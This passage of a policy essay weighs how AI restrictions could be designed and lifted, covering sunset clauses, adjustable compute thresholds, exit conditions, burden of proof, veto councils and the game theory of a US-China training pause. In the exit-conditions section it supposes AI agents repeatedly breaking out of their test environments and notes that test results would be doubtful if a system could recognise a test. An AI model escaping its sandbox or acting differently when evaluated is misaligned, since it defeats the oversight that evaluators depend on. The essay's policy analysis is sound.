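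A rule without an end date also favours whoever profits from keeping it. After several years, that may include the biggest developers, if a licensing system has protected them from competitors. Drafters can also prevent opponents from ending a restriction by stalling its renewal if they guarantee a vote before the deadline, much as Congress has guaranteed votes on some trade agreements. An expiring restriction could also be replaced by a milder one. If a halt gave way to licensing, for example, developers would have less to gain from blocking its renewal.

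I don't see how these replies could fully answer the objection when the restriction is a halt. Established companies might defend a licensing system, but under a halt nearly all of them would want to resume training.

### Reviews and adjustable limits

A scheduled review deals with neglect, where officials are willing to loosen a rule but never get round to it. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would hold a review conference every three years. But if the conference achieved nothing, the limits would stay in force, as the whaling limits did after their promised review. McMurtry describes sunset laws as combining a review with the threat of termination, but this agreement has only the review.

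If an agency can change a threshold, legislators don't have to pass a new statute whenever the technology changes. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) illustrates this with the $100 million training-cost threshold in SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind DeepSeek-R1. An agency could have changed the figure fairly quickly, but the legislature would have had to pass another bill. Earlier versions of SB 1047 left the definition to regulators, and legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups.

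The start-ups had a point, because an agency that can raise a threshold can also lower it. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can already change the EU AI Act's computing threshold without full parliamentary approval. They suggest adjusting a limit whenever a new model matches earlier performance with less computation, which would mean lowering it. To let the limit move both ways, a drafter could add a rule for raising it, for instance after models trained at the limit had passed an agreed set of tests for two years. The rule would need a deadline for the agency to respond, or the limit could stay unchanged, as the guidelines that followed Asilomar did at first.

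### Exit conditions

An exit condition is meant to prevent endless postponement by stating in advance what must happen before a restriction is lifted. The best-known one for AI comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published in October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments should lift only once scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it.

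Scher and colleagues offer a longer list of conditions as a starting point for debate. World leaders might add others about unemployment, the concentration of power and international stability. Each addition would give people who don't fear extinction a reason to keep the halt.

| Condition for lifting the restriction | Proposed in | Could anyone tell that it had been met? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus on safety | Statement on Superintelligence | By survey, if someone set a figure |
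| Public support | Statement on Superintelligence | By poll, if someone set a figure |
| Years of success in solving alignment problems | Scher and colleagues | Only for systems weaker than the banned ones |
| Consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence | Scher and colleagues | By survey, but without direct tests |
| Strong controls on misuse and proliferation | Scher and colleagues | Partly, through inspections and tests |
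| A globally monitored development project | Scher and colleagues | Yes, though its caution would be open to dispute |
| Better monitoring of models | Jakub Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 | Yes, if companies agreed on tests |

Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A treaty could require that share to fall below 5 percent before lifting restrictions. But the respondents would then know that their answers decided whether the restrictions were lifted, and many of their careers would depend on the result.

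Public support is easier to measure, but it may come only after a technology has been shown to work. Gallup found a majority in favour of IVF only after the first healthy baby had been born, so a rule that required public support first might have prevented the birth that helped to create that support. With superintelligence, support might come before development. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. If they meant this literally, many of them should accept its development once scientists agree.

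Scher and colleagues want a track record, but they also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, where people might not survive a failure. Even if researchers spent a decade solving problems in permitted models, a sceptic could fairly say that this proved little about the forbidden ones.

A narrower condition could be much easier to check. Suppose a government halts training because AI agents keep breaking out of their test environments. To be 95 percent confident that a system breaks out in fewer than 1 percent of runs, evaluators need about 300 consecutive runs without a breakout, which they could automate. The result would be doubtful if the system could recognise a test, and it would not cover other dangers, but everyone could see whether the system had passed.

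### The burden of proof

The Statement's first condition started an argument about how much proof of safety it would require. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had opposed superintelligence forever. He was worried about waiting until it was proven safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was surprised, since he thought the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

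Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe. He would instead require developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most technologies, because never building it would also have large downsides. Developers might eventually meet that standard, but people would still have to agree on what level is acceptable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the Statement did not call for a ban "in the usual sense", since it only required adequate safety measures. For developers, though, a requirement that nobody could meet for thirty years would have the same effect as a thirty-year ban.

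Drafters could shift the burden of proof after a set period. For the first two years, say, a developer would have to show that a system was safe enough, and after that the regulator could refuse permission only by identifying a specific danger. The FDA did something similar in 1987 for drugs against the most urgent diseases. The change would prevent a halt from lasting merely because developers could not prove their systems safe enough. It would be a bad rule if regulators were poor at finding dangers, because they would have to permit systems whose dangers they had missed.

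### Who decides

The treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book lets a majority of its council change the computing thresholds. Scher and colleagues would instead start with a council of two, the United States and China, and either could veto a change. They present this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it would also let one government keep the limits in place worldwide after everyone else thought the danger had passed.

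The council may grow, and every new member would get a veto. If each member independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing to lift a limit, the chance that all of them agree is 64 percent with two members but only 33 percent with five.

The same problem arises with individual training runs. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, so either could block a rival country's safe medical model for commercial reasons. The draft lets the agreement's technical body exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but the council members can veto those exemptions too.

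A domestic agency can act faster than a legislature or a council of rival states. Winter and Bullock accept that giving an agency this power is less democratic, and they note that the US Supreme Court has recently limited how much power Congress may hand to agencies. Officials who fear blame may also leave their power to loosen restrictions unused, as the European Commission did with seed.

### What to keep running during a pause

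A restriction can become permanent in practice if the people and equipment needed to resume are gone. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning existing AI chips and the factories that supply them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to stop it. The group chose instead to keep the chips, under inspection, so people could continue using current models. That choice would also help any country that later resumed lawfully.

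Their draft does less to preserve skills. It restricts research on better training methods and limits training runs above 10²² operations to techniques on an approved list. Engineers could stay in practice, but with methods that had barely changed since the halt began. Allowing more research would make it easier to resume development, but it would also help anyone who wanted to train a forbidden system on fewer chips.

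### Building capacity before imposing rules

Winter and Bullock would rather governments not impose a heavy restriction yet. They think AI as consequential as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that governments will have to regulate it in some way because of its military uses. They think governments should start recruiting experts and setting up secure testing now, because this takes years. But they also think regulatory regimes are "stickier" than people expect, so governments should avoid detailed rules until they know what they are regulating.

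This approach, which its proponents call radical optionality, includes mandatory reports from developers, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft and funding for far more expert staff. It is "radical" because governments would spend almost without limit on such preparation. Its proponents think a measure would easily be worth funding even if there were a 95 percent chance of wasting the money.

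They also recommend if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. A legislature could write such a rule so that it stops applying when the trigger no longer holds.

One objection is that officials with more capacity to regulate will find more reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise them, and that most of the proposed measures give officials information rather than power over companies. They left out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to concentrate power. As an example, they cite a dispute in which the US government appeared to be misusing wartime and national security powers to punish Anthropic.

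Leaving out emergency powers protects companies from a hasty ban, but officials could then learn that a training run was dangerous and lack the authority to stop it. The essay also does not say what evidence should move a government from preparation to regulation. Amodei took the July attack on Hugging Face as a reason to slow the whole industry, but someone else could accept every premise of the essay and call for more monitoring instead.

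The proposed capacity would be valuable even to people who want an immediate halt, because a government with its own evaluators could judge whether an exit condition had been met without relying on developers who wanted to resume or campaigners who opposed resuming.

### A pause that rivals will believe in

If one official can lift a pause quickly, that official can also abandon it under pressure, and other countries will consider this before they join. Suppose the United States proposes that it and China both stop frontier training for three years. China gains 10 points of security if both countries keep the pause, loses 30 if it stops and the United States resumes early, and gains nothing if it stays out. China should join only if it thinks the United States is more than 75 percent likely to keep the pause for all three years.

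If the president can end the American pause by order, and there is a 10 percent chance each year that he gives in to pressure, the pause has a 73 percent chance of lasting three years, and China stays out. If ending it takes sixty votes in the Senate and the yearly chance of that happening falls to 3 percent, the chance that the pause lasts three years rises to 91 percent, and China joins.

Suppose that researchers solve the safety problem by the end of the third year. A president with the power to lift the pause alone could do so that week. If ending it instead takes sixty senators, and there is only a 20 percent chance each year of finding them, the pause will last another five years on average. China joined because of that voting rule, but the rule also prolongs the pause after the safety problem is solved.

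A fixed term avoids part of this problem. The two countries could make it very hard to leave during the three years and let the pause lapse afterwards unless both renewed it. They would lose some time if the danger passed early, and might have to negotiate a renewal in a hurry if it hadn't. Scher and colleagues prefer an unlimited term, and mention that governments could strengthen the commitment further by giving the United States and China each the ability to shut down the other's AI chips permanently. Each country would then have little to gain from leaving, but couldn't be sure it would still have an AI industry to restart when the pause ended.

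Inspection is a better solution. If inspectors would detect American training within weeks, and China could resume before it fell far behind, China might lose only 10 points from an early American exit. It should then join if the pause has more than a 50 percent chance of lasting, and even the pause that the president can lift by order would meet that threshold. But China would have to keep enough chips and trained staff ready to resume, which would also help it to cheat.
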